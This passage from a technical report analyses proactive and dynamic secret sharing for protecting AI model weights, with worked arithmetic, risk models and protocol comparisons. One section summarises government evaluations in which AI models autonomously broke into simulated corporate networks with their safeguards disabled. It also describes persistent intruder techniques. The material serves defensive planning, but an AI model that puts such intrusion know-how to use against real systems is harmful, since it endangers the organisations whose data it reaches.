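Schultz goes further, arguing that a server that has lost its keys needs new ones and, since the other servers identify it only by its keys, "we may as well consider it to be a new server". A scheme that can admit a new server in this way can also admit a different machine.

### Moving the shares to a new committee

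Some compromised servers cannot be restored. An intruder who has altered a server's firmware, the software built into its chips that runs before the operating system, may survive both a reboot and a complete reinstallation of the disks. *Communication-Optimal Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, 2015) gives this kind of permanent compromise as a reason to let the set of servers change. Cryptographers call the servers that hold shares in a given epoch the committee, and they call a scheme dynamic proactive secret sharing (DPSS) if its committee can change from one epoch to the next.

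The old servers cannot safely copy their shares to new machines. Each share would then have existed in two places, so an attacker who compromised old server 3 and new server 1 would hold the shares 14 and 8, which are enough to compute the secret. Schultz warns of this danger when the old and new groups together contain more than *t* compromised servers.

Resharing avoids the problem because each old server splits its share instead of passing it on whole. Suppose the servers hold the original shares, 8, 11 and 14, and server 3 has compromised firmware. Servers 1 and 2 could rebuild the secret as 2·8 − 11, but each can do its own part of this calculation without the whole ever being done in one place. Server 1 doubles its share and gets 16. Server 2 multiplies its share by −1 and gets −11, which is 6 modulo 17. The two results add up to 22, which is 5 modulo 17, the original secret.

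Each old server now treats its result as a secret in its own right and shares it among the new servers with a random line:

| | For new server 1 | For new server 2 | For new server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old server 1 shares 16 with 16 + 4*x* | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Old server 2 shares 6 with 6 + 2*x* | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| New share (total mod 17) | 11 | 0 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 6*x*, so they still encode the secret. For example, new servers 1 and 2 can recover it by computing 2·11 − 0 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. Old server 3 neither sent nor received anything. *Pivot* uses the same procedure to hand over an online service's key without changing the key.

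An attacker can now control one server in each committee without learning the secret. Suppose the attacker controls old server 1 and new server 3. Old server 1 gives the attacker the share 8 and the line 16 + 4*x*. New server 3 gives the attacker 12, but a single point on old server 2's line reveals nothing about the value it hides. In general, resharing withstands *t* compromised servers in the old committee and *t*′ in the new one, where *t*′ is the new committee's limit.

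A compromised old server could still ruin the secret during resharing. If old server 1 shared 15 instead of 16, the new shares would be consistent with one another but would encode the wrong secret, 4. The new servers can catch this by checking the fingerprints. Old server 1's share has the fingerprint 61, so twice that share must have the fingerprint 61² = 13, and old server 1's commitment to the starting value of its line must also be 13. The number 16 passes because 8¹⁶ = 13.

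Schultz credits Desmedt and Jajodia with the idea of resharing a secret to a new group, but their 1997 scheme had no check on the data sent by the old servers. Wong, Wang and Wing added one in 2002, but their scheme requires every new server to stay honest throughout the transfer. The new servers also can't tell which old server sent bad data, so they have to retry with different sets of old servers until they find a set that is entirely honest. In the worst case, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the size of the committee.

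All the new servers must also use contributions from the same set of old servers. The multipliers 2 and −1 are right only for servers 1 and 2. Servers 1 and 3 would have to multiply their shares by 10 and 8 instead, and would draw different lines. If one new server used contributions from the first pair and another used contributions from the second, their shares would not combine to give the secret.

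### Intruders in both committees

Baron and colleagues explain why it is insecure to adapt the refresh described earlier, in which the servers add shares of zero, directly to a change of committee. In this adaptation, the old servers would choose a random mask with the value zero at *x* = 0, add it to the secret polynomial, and deliver the new values to the new servers.

Suppose the old servers use the mask 6*x*. Their line changes from 5 + 3*x* to 5 + 9*x*, and the three new servers receive 14, 6 and 15. An intruder on old server 1 can add its share, 8, to its part of the mask, 6, and obtain 14, which is a valid share in the new epoch. If the same attacker is also on new server 2, the second share is 6, and 2·14 − 6 = 22, which reduces to the secret, 5, modulo 17, even though each committee had only one compromised server.

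With a fixed committee, this attack exceeds the compromise limit, because the server compromised during the refresh counts toward the limit in both epochs. With two separate committees, the attacker may compromise *t* servers in the old one and *t*′ in the new one. Under the simple mask, this gives them *t* + *t*′ different shares of the new polynomial, and *t*′ + 1 are enough to reconstruct it.

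The scheme Schultz developed with Barbara Liskov and Moses Liskov prevents the old servers from learning their own values of the mask. For each new server, the old servers generate an additional random polynomial that is zero at that server's position, and they learn only the sum of this polynomial and the mask. Suppose the new servers are numbered 4, 5 and 6, so that none reuses an old position. For new server 4, the additional line might be 2(*x* − 4). Its sum with the mask 6*x* is 0 at old server 1 and 8 at old server 2. Old server 1 sends 8 + 0 = 8, and old server 2 sends 11 + 8 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. New server 4 extends the line through these points to its own position, where the additional line is zero, and gets 7. This is the correct share, since 5 + 9·4 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17.

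Old server 1 has seen only the 0, which could result from any value of the mask. An attacker who has compromised both old server 1 and new server 4 still lacks one number, so every possible secret remains equally likely. Each new server requires a separate additional polynomial.

Baron and colleagues avoid that overhead by secret-sharing the mask itself. The old servers jointly generate random numbers that exist only as shares, so no server ever has the mask itself. They also split their own shares into pieces and distribute these among themselves. For new server 2, each old server holds one piece of 11, the old line's value there, and one piece of 12, the mask's value. It adds the two pieces and sends the sum to new server 2, which combines the sums to get 23, which reduces to 6, without access to the 11 or the 12.

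The scheme also handles accusations in an unusual way, in that the new servers never have to find out who lied. When one old server accuses another of sending inconsistent data, the new servers stop relying on both and ignore any later accusation that involves either. At least one of the two must be compromised, so the new servers lose at most one honest old server for each compromised one.

The guarantees of Baron and colleagues' scheme do not depend on any problem being hard for a computer, which is attractive for a secret that must last for decades. One version tolerates the compromise of just under a third of the committee's servers. Another tolerates close to half, with a tiny probability of failure, by replacing each server with a group of servers that jointly do its work. In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues consider that technique impractical, and by their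 account tolerating even a third this way would take 576 groups of 576 servers. A company is unlikely to spread its model weights over that many machines.

*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol designed for blockchains, where committee members come and go. It raises the number of shares needed to recover the secret during a handover. The method uses a polynomial in two variables, which one can picture as a table of numbers with the secret in the corner. Each old server holds one row. Each new server then collects one number per row during the handover, which gives it a column. Any *t* + 1 rows determine the secret, but it takes 2*t* + 1 columns, because the polynomial has a higher degree in one variable than in the other.

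An attacker with *t* rows from the old committee and *t* columns from the new one cannot work out the corner. While the new servers hold columns, they generate a random table with zero in the corner and add it to the existing one. The old servers take no part, so an intruder on one of them cannot update its row. The new servers then exchange numbers so that each holds a row of the new table, and *t* + 1 shares are again enough to work out the corner.

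### Raising and lowering *t*

An owner may want to adjust *t* as circumstances change. Schultz gives the example of a newly discovered flaw in Windows, which might justify a higher *t* until a patch is available. Baron and colleagues suggest raising *t* during an attack and lowering it afterwards to save work.

Resharing makes this easy, because the old servers can choose the degree of the polynomials they draw. To go from *t* = 1 to *t* = 2, servers 1 and 2 share their 16 and 6 with quadratics instead of straight lines, for example 16 + 4*x* + *x*² and 6 + 2*x* + *x*². The sum is 5 + 6*x* + 2*x*², and a new committee of five receives 13, 8, 7, 10 and 0. Three servers are now needed to rebuild the secret, and the first three would compute 3·13 − 3·8 + 7 = 22, which is 5. To return to *t* = 1, any three of the five reshare with straight lines.

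A higher *t* protects only the new shares. Anyone with two of the old shares, such as 8 and 11, can still compute the secret, however many servers the new committee requires. An owner who raises *t* in response to an attack therefore has to do it before the attacker has collected enough old shares.

Masks make *t* harder to reduce than to raise. Adding a random curve to a line produces a curve, but adding one to a curve will almost never produce a line. According to Baron and colleagues, Schultz's approach keeps the degree unchanged and gives every server extra shares belonging to imaginary committee members. If *t* = 2 and every server also receives the same imaginary member's share, two real servers hold three distinct shares and can rebuild the secret, so the effective limit drops to 1. The servers must still do the work of the larger committee.

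Baron and colleagues' own method reduces the work, but it limits how much the committee's size can change at once. The committee can at most double or halve in one transfer. It also must not shrink so much that the compromised old servers could work out the new polynomials, or grow so much that the honest old servers could no longer compute them when some shares are false. An owner who wants a much larger or smaller committee needs several transfers.

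### When messages can arrive late

Herzberg and colleagues, Baron and colleagues, and CHURP all assume that messages between honest servers arrive by a known deadline, so a server that stays silent past it counts as faulty. This assumption lets the protocols tolerate faults in nearly half the committee, but an attacker who can slow down the network can make honest servers appear faulty. Yurek and colleagues note that a server with a temporary outage has to leave the protocol and counts toward the limit on faulty servers, so the protocol can tolerate fewer real intruders.

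Late messages can also damage the secret. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, an accused server has to respond to the accusation publicly. If its response reaches only some servers in time, the servers will include different sets of contributions in their new shares, which will no longer lie on one line.

Protocols for asynchronous networks, in which messages may take any length of time, do not use deadlines. A server in such a network cannot tell whether a missing message is late or will never come. It can wait for only *n* − *t* answers, because *t* compromised servers may never reply. But the servers that have not replied may be honest and slow, in which case up to *t* of the answers received may be false. To guarantee *t* + 1 correct answers, *n* must be at least 3*t* + 1.

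For *t* = 1, this means four servers instead of three, and for *t* = 2, seven instead of five. With four servers, the protocol waits for three answers, so even if one is false, two good ones remain. Most of the asynchronous protocols that Yurek and colleagues compare reach this limit, but Shanrang requires that fewer than a quarter of the servers be compromised, so it needs five servers for *t* = 1.

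The servers must still agree on one set of contributions, which becomes the hardest part when there is no deadline. In Schultz's protocol, a coordinating server proposes a set and the others vote on it. If the coordinator stalls, they replace it. The result is always correct, but the protocol is guaranteed to finish only if message delays eventually stop growing, so Yurek and colleagues class it as partially synchronous.

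Their own protocol has no such condition. Each old server reshares its share using a method which guarantees that if one honest server receives a valid piece, all the honest ones eventually will. The servers then agree by vote on one set of completed resharings, and the new servers combine those. The guarantee avoids a recovery step that other designs need. In the COBRA protocol, for example, honest servers may end up without a share because some of the others crashed at the wrong moment. They then have to recover it using a disguise that is zero at their position, as in Herzberg and colleagues' scheme.

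Yurek and colleagues also set separate limits on how many servers can misbehave and how many can leak their shares, where simpler schemes use a single limit for both. A committee of seven can tolerate two servers that send false data or stop responding. The owner can require up to five shares to rebuild the secret. If five are required, four servers can leak their shares without revealing the secret, as long as at most two of those four also misbehave. This suits model weights, because leaking them is worse than losing them.

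Three recent designs try to make asynchronous DPSS more practical:

- Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing*, give their protocol a fast path for the usual case, in which all servers are honest and messages arrive promptly, and a slower one for everything else. The basic version needs a trusted setup, meaning that somebody has to generate the public parameters honestly beforehand. They also propose two ways to do without it.
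- Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GoSSamer*, replace the usual commitments with hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, and ordinary symmetric encryption. Both are cheap to compute, and the resulting protocol should withstand quantum computers.
- Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlainDrop*, handle the commitments separately from the shares and use a form of encryption that lets servers combine encrypted shares without decrypting them. They avoid both two-variable polynomials and the costly procedure by which servers normally generate a joint key. The protocol tolerates up to a third of the servers.

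GoSSamer's approach is the most relevant to weights that must stay secret for a long time, because it doesn't rely on discrete logarithms. Hu and colleagues' fast path would help most on a private network between a company's own sites, where messages rarely arrive late.

Asynchronous protocols can weaken long-term secrecy because, without a common clock, an epoch has no fixed length. In Schultz's definition, an epoch ends for each server when that server discards its old share and keys. An attacker who delays resharing messages therefore prolongs the epoch and gains time to break into more servers of the old committee. The protocol remains correct, but the assumption that at most *t* servers are compromised in one epoch becomes harder to defend. An owner could have the servers erase their old shares after a fixed time, but would risk losing the secret if the transfer had not finished.

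Schultz describes a related attack on an uncompromised server. The attacker cuts the server off from the network, so that it misses the end of the epoch and keeps its old share. The attacker could then steal the keys of the other members of its old committee, impersonate them, and trick the server into sending its share to a fake new committee. To prevent this, Schultz uses signing keys that change every epoch, so that an attacker who steals the current key cannot sign messages for an earlier epoch.

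### Stolen shares and hidden intruders

An attacker who has copied a server's share keeps it after the server is removed. In the example, the attacker still has 14, the share from old server 3, and needs only one more share from the same epoch.

Old servers 1 and 2 must therefore erase their shares, 8 and 11, even though they are no longer on the committee. They must also erase the lines they used for resharing, because an attacker who finds the 16 in server 1's line can halve it to recover the 8. The attacker could steal these numbers even years later, when the old machines are in storage or doing other work and nobody guards them closely.

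The owner also has to know which server to remove. Baron and colleagues leave this open, but mention a vote among the servers, a decision by a trusted administrator, and a fixed schedule. The checks in these protocols expose servers that send false data or none at all. An intruder who only wants to copy the weights has no reason to do either, and a server that leaks its share but otherwise follows the protocol looks the same as an honest one.

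Restoring or removing servers on a schedule has the advantage of not depending on detection. Baron and colleagues describe a "moving target defense", in which the committee is a small, constantly changing part of a larger pool of servers. A server with compromised firmware would eventually leave the committee, although it might return. For model weights, every machine in the pool needs enough storage for a share as large as the file and has to meet the same security standard.

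Whoever chooses the new committee can steal the secret. An attacker with the administrator's credentials could name *t*′ + 1 of their own machines, and a valid resharing would then give those machines enough shares to reconstruct the secret. Requiring more than *t* servers to approve the list of new members is safer, but only if the honest servers can independently check who runs the machines on it. Several people at different sites could each confirm the new servers' keys before the transfer begins. Replacing at most *t*′ servers at a time would give them another chance to notice a false entry before the attacker has enough shares.

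## How much protection refresh gives over several years

Refresh limits an attacker to the shares they can steal within one epoch. The protection this gives over several years depends on how often intruders get in, how long they stay, and whether they can get into several servers at once. A simple probability model shows how much each factor matters.

### A five-year example

This example is the report's own calculation and uses invented rates. Seven servers hold shares of the weights and any four can rebuild them, so *t* = 3. Each month, an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given server and copying its whole share, independently of the other servers. The owner wants to keep the weights secret for five years, or 60 months.

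If the servers never refresh, every theft counts for the whole five years. A given server escapes for 60 months with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.547, so the attacker gets its share with probability 0.453. On average that makes 3.2 stolen shares out of seven, and four is not unusual. The exact chance of four or more is the sum, for *k* from 4 to 7, of

C(7, *k*) · 0.453^*k* · 0.547^(7 − *k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* servers out of seven. The sum is about 0.40, so the owner loses the secret with probability 40%.

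If the servers refresh their shares every month and remove any intruders at the same time, the attacker needs four shares from the same month. The attacker compromises four particular servers in one month with probability 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. There are 35 ways to choose four servers out of seven, so the monthly risk is about 3.4 in 10 million. Over 60 months, the risk is 0.002%, or about one in 50,000.

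Halving the epoch length makes each theft half as likely within one epoch, so four thefts in the same epoch become about 16 times less likely. But there are twice as many epochs, so the total risk falls by a factor of about eight.

The owner needs to both refresh the shares and remove intruders from the servers. If nobody removed the intruders, the attacker could read four current shares after getting into a fourth server, so the risk would go back to 40%.

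### Servers that fail together

The 0.002% figure holds only if the servers fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each month of an event that exposes all seven at once, such as a flaw in software they all run. The chance of at least one such event in five years is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%. Independent break-ins add only about 0.002 percentage points, so the total risk is also about 5.8%. Refreshing weekly or raising the threshold would leave it at 5.8%.

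Such common causes are easy to find. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security firm Mandiant in 2025. Attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws, which accounted for 32% of intrusions. On average, they started exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days before its patch came out. If all seven servers ran the flawed program, even an owner who installed every patch immediately would have been too late.

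Servers can also share a layer that their owner rarely thinks about. Many companies use virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor can run several of them on one physical computer. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that encrypted the storage beneath the hypervisor, disabling every virtual machine at once. Someone with that access can usually copy the storage too, so seven virtual servers on one platform may protect a secret little better than a single server would. Other attackers created administrator accounts that survived password changes, or stole keys from software suppliers and used them to enter the networks of the suppliers' customers.

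An owner can limit the damage by making sure that no more than *t* servers share a program, administrator, supplier or building. With seven servers and *t* = 3, this means splitting them into at least three groups, such as three, two and two. Suppose each group has its own 0.1% monthly chance of an event that exposes all its servers. An event in the largest group gives the attacker three shares, so they still need a fourth from another group in the same month. The five-year risk falls from 5.8% to about 0.3%.

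This requires the owner to maintain three platforms to patch and test, three teams that cannot log in to one another's machines, and three sites. Each site would need its own people to run the 262 controls that RAND lists for SL3, since a single team running them everywhere would again be a common weakness. More staff and suppliers also give an attacker more people to bribe and more products to exploit. But even if this doubled each server's own risk to 2% a month, the five-year total would be only about 0.6%.

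Some dependencies between servers are hard to remove. All the servers have to follow the same refresh protocol, and if they use the same program to do it, one malicious update could expose every share. The owner could commission a second and third implementation, but this would add more code to check and more ways for a refresh to fail. Any event that can still expose all seven servers adds its full probability to the total risk.

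### How long intruders stay

The model also assumes that the monthly cleaning works. According to Kutscher, the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them continuing access, stayed for nearly 400 days.

A stay of 122 days spans four monthly refreshes and exposes shares from five epochs, because an intruder present during a refresh counts in the epochs before and after it. If every intruder in the model stayed that long despite the cleaning, the five-year risk from independent break-ins would rise from 0.002% to about 0.5%. With stays of 400 days, that risk would be about 7%, more than the common cause contributes.

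These medians probably understate how long intruders stay, because investigators can only count those who were eventually found. But the medians measure time spent anywhere in a victim's network, and an intruder might spend only part of that time on any one server. A monthly reinstallation would also remove many intruders who had no reason to expect it.

Reinstalling the servers may not be enough to keep out an intruder who uses BRICKSTORM. Attackers put it on equipment such as routers and virtual private network (VPN) gateways, which usually cannot run security software, and it routinely survives reboots and standard cleanup. Cleaning the share servers would not remove it, and an intruder could use it to break into them again after each refresh. Kutscher also notes that many organizations delete their logs after 90 days. An owner who did so and discovered a 400-day intrusion would have no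 record of how it began, and might not be able to tell which servers the intruder had entered in which epoch.

Some intrusions last longer than the five years in the model. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia found Velvet Ant, a group linked to China, had kept access to a large organization's isolated network since 2016. The group installed altered versions of the Linux components that check passwords and captured what people typed. An administrator who logged in to such a machine to repair it could have given the group a password that also worked on other machines.

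Bulgaria discovered a similar case in its state administration. Fakti.bg's *Expert* reports that intruders installed malicious files in 2021, infected several hundred computers, servers and virtual machines, and used phishing, software flaws and compromised accounts to maintain access. The national cybersecurity center discovered the breach on 23 June 2026, when security software detected after-hours activity on an employee's account while the employee was elsewhere. Paganini (2026), in *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying*, says that the attacker remains unknown, so the espionage was not necessarily carried out by a state.

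With several hundred infected machines, the Bulgarian intruders may well have been able to read four share servers on that network at the same time, in which case no epoch would have been short enough. More encouragingly, officials put the amount they took at 130 gigabytes or more over five years, and a single share of a 1 TB file is nearly eight times that. In the model, an attacker can copy a whole share as soon as they get in, but copying 1 TB within a month would actually mean sending about 390 kilobytes per second from each of four servers unnoticed. A slower attacker who controlled all four could still copy the same section of each share every month and recover the file piece by piece.

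### How quickly an attacker can take four servers

Refreshing the shares every month helps if an attacker normally needs more than a month to compromise four servers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results in 2026 that make this harder to assume.

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Anthropic's model became the first to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. The network was weakly defended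 and nobody was monitoring it.

AISI then built a harder target called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken it without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

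The models had to obtain the main administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the company's research domain, a group of Windows machines managed together. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

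If all seven share servers belonged to that research domain, one successful run would have exposed them all. If each server were instead in its own network, as well protected as Zero Energy, an attacker working at the median speed could compromise four of them one after another in about 62 hours, for less than $700. Attacking them in parallel would take roughly a day. A monthly epoch would therefore be far too long, but the time it takes to refresh a terabyte limits how much the owner can shorten the epoch.

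That calculation is close to a worst case. Zorz lists the test's limitations: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, an important Windows protection for stored credentials was off, and a setup error gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to earn. The network also had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or that it could evade a capable security team. An attacker who must stay hidden from such a team may need weeks to do what takes hours in a simulation.

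The results cast doubt on a constant break-in rate of 1% a month. Because the attacker needs four shares, the risk grows roughly with the fourth power of the break-in rate while that rate is small. With monthly refresh and no common cause of break-ins, a monthly rate of 5% gives a five-year risk of 1.2%, 10% gives 15%, and 20% gives 87%. If cheap automated attacks made break-ins ten times as frequent, the chance of losing the secret would rise from near zero to about one in seven.

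The break-in rate may also rise during the five years. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models exceeded that trend. Owners also can't count on safeguards to stop attackers from using such models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that recent open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, so the net effect on break-ins is uncertain, but a plan that works only if the rate stays at 1% a month leaves little room for an increase.

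### The risk of losing the weights

Requiring six of the seven servers to cooperate would make it extremely unlikely that an attacker could hold enough shares at the same time, but losing two shares would then leave the owner unable to recover the secret.

Suppose each server also has a 1% chance per month of losing its share, through a failed drive, a mistake or an attacker who wipes it. At the end of the month the others restore the missing share, provided that enough of them remain. Again the rates are invented, and the model leaves out common causes:

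| Shares needed to rebuild | *t* | Five-year risk of theft | Five-year risk of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.00001% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 5 | under 0.0000001% | 11% |
| 7 | 6 | under 0.0000001% | 99% |

Raising the threshold from four shares to five cuts the risk of theft by 0.002 percentage points and adds 0.2 points to the risk of loss. It does not reduce the 5.8% risk from an event that exposes every server. A higher threshold makes more sense if break-ins are much more common than lost shares, or if the owner has a safe backup.

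A single cause can also make several servers lose their shares. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now deliberately attack backup systems and delete backups from cloud storage so that victims cannot recover. The advice to defenders is to keep backups outside the company's main login system, on storage that nobody can alter or delete. But a backup of an encrypted share is useless for recovery once the server has destroyed the old key, so the owner would need a new backup in every epoch or a separate copy of the weights under some other protection.

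The refresh can also destroy the secret. Suppose a power failure interrupts it when three servers have switched to new shares and erased the old ones, three still hold only old shares, and the seventh has lost everything. Neither set has the four shares needed to rebuild the weights. Servers can avoid this by keeping their old shares until enough others confirm that they hold valid new ones, but this gives an intruder more time to find both old and new shares.

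Moving the shares to a new committee adds more chances for error, because every new machine must be genuine, be reachable and hold a valid share before the old machines erase theirs. An owner who moves the shares more often removes hidden intruders sooner but takes that risk more often.

### Choosing the length of an epoch

The following table assumes that each refresh has a one in 10,000 chance of making the weights unrecoverable. The theft figures come from the original model, with *t* = 3, a 1% monthly chance of compromise and no common cause.

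| Refresh | Number in five years | Five-year risk of theft | Five-year risk of loss from a failed refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 260 | 0.00003% | 2.6% |
| Monthly | 60 | 0.002% | 0.6% |
| Quarterly | 20 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Half-yearly | 10 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Yearly | 5 | 2% | 0.05% |
| Never | 0 | 40% | 0% |

If theft and loss were equally bad, quarterly refresh would be the best of these choices. An owner who considers theft much worse would refresh monthly. Refreshing weekly instead of monthly hardly reduces the risk of theft but more than quadruples the risk of loss. The best interval also depends on how often break-ins occur and how often refreshes fail. Testing can make failures rarer, so an owner should rehearse the refresh on worthless data before relying on it.

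Falk and colleagues argue for shorter epochs, which leave an attacker less time to compromise servers in each one. In their protocols, each server exchanges messages with only a fixed number of others, so adding servers does not increase the work for each one. But the version that protects against both theft and corruption needs more than 2*t*² servers. For *t* = 3, that means securing and keeping separate at least 19 servers instead of seven. A designer can also make the system withstand more servers that leak if it withstands fewer that send false data.

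Proposals for long-term archives use longer intervals. Smith suggests refreshing periodically, for example once a year, as well as after a security event or when the user asks. The archive is meant to last a human lifetime or more. If an attacker had a 1% chance of compromising each server in a given month, seven servers with yearly refresh would have about a 30% chance of losing the secret within 80 years, compared with 0.03% for monthly refresh. However, Smith proposes using independent storage companies in different places, ideally large, reputable ones. If the monthly chance of compromising each company were only 0.1%, yearly refresh would keep the 80-year risk below 0.01%.

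Archives and companies protecting model weights also have different priorities. Smith calls reliability the most basic requirement of an archive, since its purpose is to preserve data, and fewer refreshes mean fewer chances to lose it. A company's weights may need secrecy for only a few years, until newer models overtake them, but they attract determined attackers from the first day, which is a reason to refresh monthly or quarterly rather than yearly.

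An extra refresh after an alarm is worthwhile for either kind of data, but it cannot replace scheduled refreshes. If the Bulgarian administration had refreshed its shares only when it detected an intruder, the first refresh would have come after five years.

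## Communication costs for many small secrets

The servers must exchange data at every refresh, which limits how often they can replace their shares. Most research on this traffic concerns small secrets such as signing keys. In some protocols, the traffic for one secret grows with the fourth power of the number of servers. Other protocols process secrets in large batches, and the best of them keep the average traffic per secret constant as servers are added.

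### What the published figures count

In Herzberg and colleagues' refresh, each server sends one value to every other server. With seven servers, each sends 6 values, for a total of 42. For *n* servers, communication is O(*n*) per server and O(*n*²) in total, meaning that it grows at most in proportion to *n* and *n*², respectively. This notation ignores constant factors, so it doesn't give the actual number of bytes.

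Authors also choose whether to count messages or bytes, whether to report the cost for one secret or the average over a batch (the "amortized" cost), and whether to assume the normal case or the worst one. Schultz counts bytes to rule out "gimmicks that trade number of messages for message size". In his protocol, each server sends about *t*³ bytes if everyone is honest. If *t* servers cheat, they can send their proposals only to the coordinating server, which then has to send about *t*⁴ bytes to pass them on to everyone.

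The comparison also depends on how broadcasts are counted. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, each server broadcasts *t* commitments for every secret. The total stays at *n*² only if a broadcast counts as one transmission. On an ordinary network, a server may have to send a separate copy to every other server. With seven servers and *t* = 3, the commitments would then add 126 transmissions to the original 42.

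The two best-known comparison tables use different units. Baron and colleagues list the total traffic per secret, averaged over a batch where a scheme uses batches. Falk and colleagues list the traffic of one server in one epoch, so their figures must be multiplied by *n* for comparison. After this conversion, the tables match for Herzberg and colleagues' scheme (*n*²) and for a 2002 scheme by Cachin and colleagues for networks with unpredictable delays (*n*⁴). They differ for the scheme of Schultz, Liskov and Liskov, where Baron and colleagues' figure is *n*⁴ and Falk and colleagues' converted figure is *n*².

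Schultz's analysis in his 2007 thesis supports the higher figure. Each old server proposes a separate polynomial for every new server, so its proposal contains about *n*² numbers. It sends this proposal to all the old servers, so each server sends about *n*³ numbers and together they send about *n*⁴. The coordinator's extra work in the worst case is also about *n*⁴, so the total grows at the same rate whether or not anyone cheats. For the protocol in the thesis, Falk and colleagues' figure is too low by a factor of *n*².

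More recent protocols need less communication. Feng, Gao and colleagues' *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Reconfiguration and Its Applications* lists a total of *n*³ for Yurek and colleagues' protocol and about 30*n*² for its own. The newer protocol saves traffic by checking only about 30 randomly chosen contributions, which almost certainly include an honest one. Since 30*n*² is smaller than *n*³ only when *n* exceeds 30, the method helps only committees with more than about 30 members. The average falls to *n* per secret in two batched protocols, Xing and colleagues' GoSSamer and the one that Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues (2025) present in *Computationally and Communication Efficient Batched Asynchronous DPSS from Lightweight Cryptography*.

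The following table shows how the total traffic per secret in one refresh or transfer grows. It counts each value, commitment or signature as one unit and a broadcast as one transmission.

| Scheme | Can the committee change? | Copes with late messages? | Compromised servers tolerated | Total traffic per secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues | No | No | under *n*/2 | *n*² |
| Cachin and colleagues | No | Yes | under *n*/3 | *n*⁴ |
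| Wong, Wang and Wing | Yes | No | under *n*/2 | exponential |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | under *n*/3 | exponential |
| Schultz | Yes | Yes | under *n*/3 | *n*⁴ |
| Yurek and colleagues | Yes | Yes | under *n*/3 | *n*³ |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | under *n*/3 | about 30*n*² |
| Xing and colleagues | Yes | Yes | under *n*/3 | *n*, in batches |
| Bandarupalli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | under *n*/3 | *n*, in batches |
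| Baron and colleagues | Yes | No | just under *n*/3 | constant, in large batches |
| Falk and colleagues | No | No | about √(*n*/2) | *n* |

The sources do not agree on every row. Schultz puts Cachin and colleagues' scheme at *t*⁴ bytes per server, which would make *n*⁵ in total, but Feng and colleagues also give *n*⁴. The schemes with exponential communication are practical only for the smallest committees. Schultz describes Zhou and colleagues' scheme as sharing the secret separately for every possible group of *t* + 1 servers. Seven servers with *t* = 2 form 35 such groups, and 31 servers with *t* = 10 form about 85 million.

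### Several secrets on one polynomial

Shamir's scheme stores one secret per polynomial, as the polynomial's value at *x* = 0. Packed sharing stores several secrets as the values of a single polynomial at different points, so one set of shares encodes them all.

Suppose seven servers are to hold the secrets 5, 7 and 11 with *t* = 2. The dealer places the secrets at *x* = 0, −1 and −2. (Modulo 17, −1 and −2 are the same as 16 and 15, so no server has these positions.) The polynomial has to pass through the three secrets and include two random numbers, to protect against the theft of two shares. If the random numbers are 3 and 1, it is

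*f*(*x*) = 5 − *x* + *x*² + *x*(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2)(3 + 1·*x*) (mod 17).

The first three terms produce the secrets, and the long product is zero at all three secret positions. The servers receive 12, 8, 14, 7, 5, 16 and 4.

The polynomial has degree 4, so any five shares determine it. Servers 1 to 5 can compute all three secrets from the same shares by using different multipliers:

- *f*(0) = 5·12 − 10·8 + 10·14 − 5·7 + 1·5 = 90, which is 5 modulo 17.
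- *f*(−1) = 15·12 − 40·8 + 45·14 − 24·7 + 5·5 = 347, which is 7.
- *f*(−2) = 35·12 − 105·8 + 126·14 − 70·7 + 15·5 = 929, which is 11.

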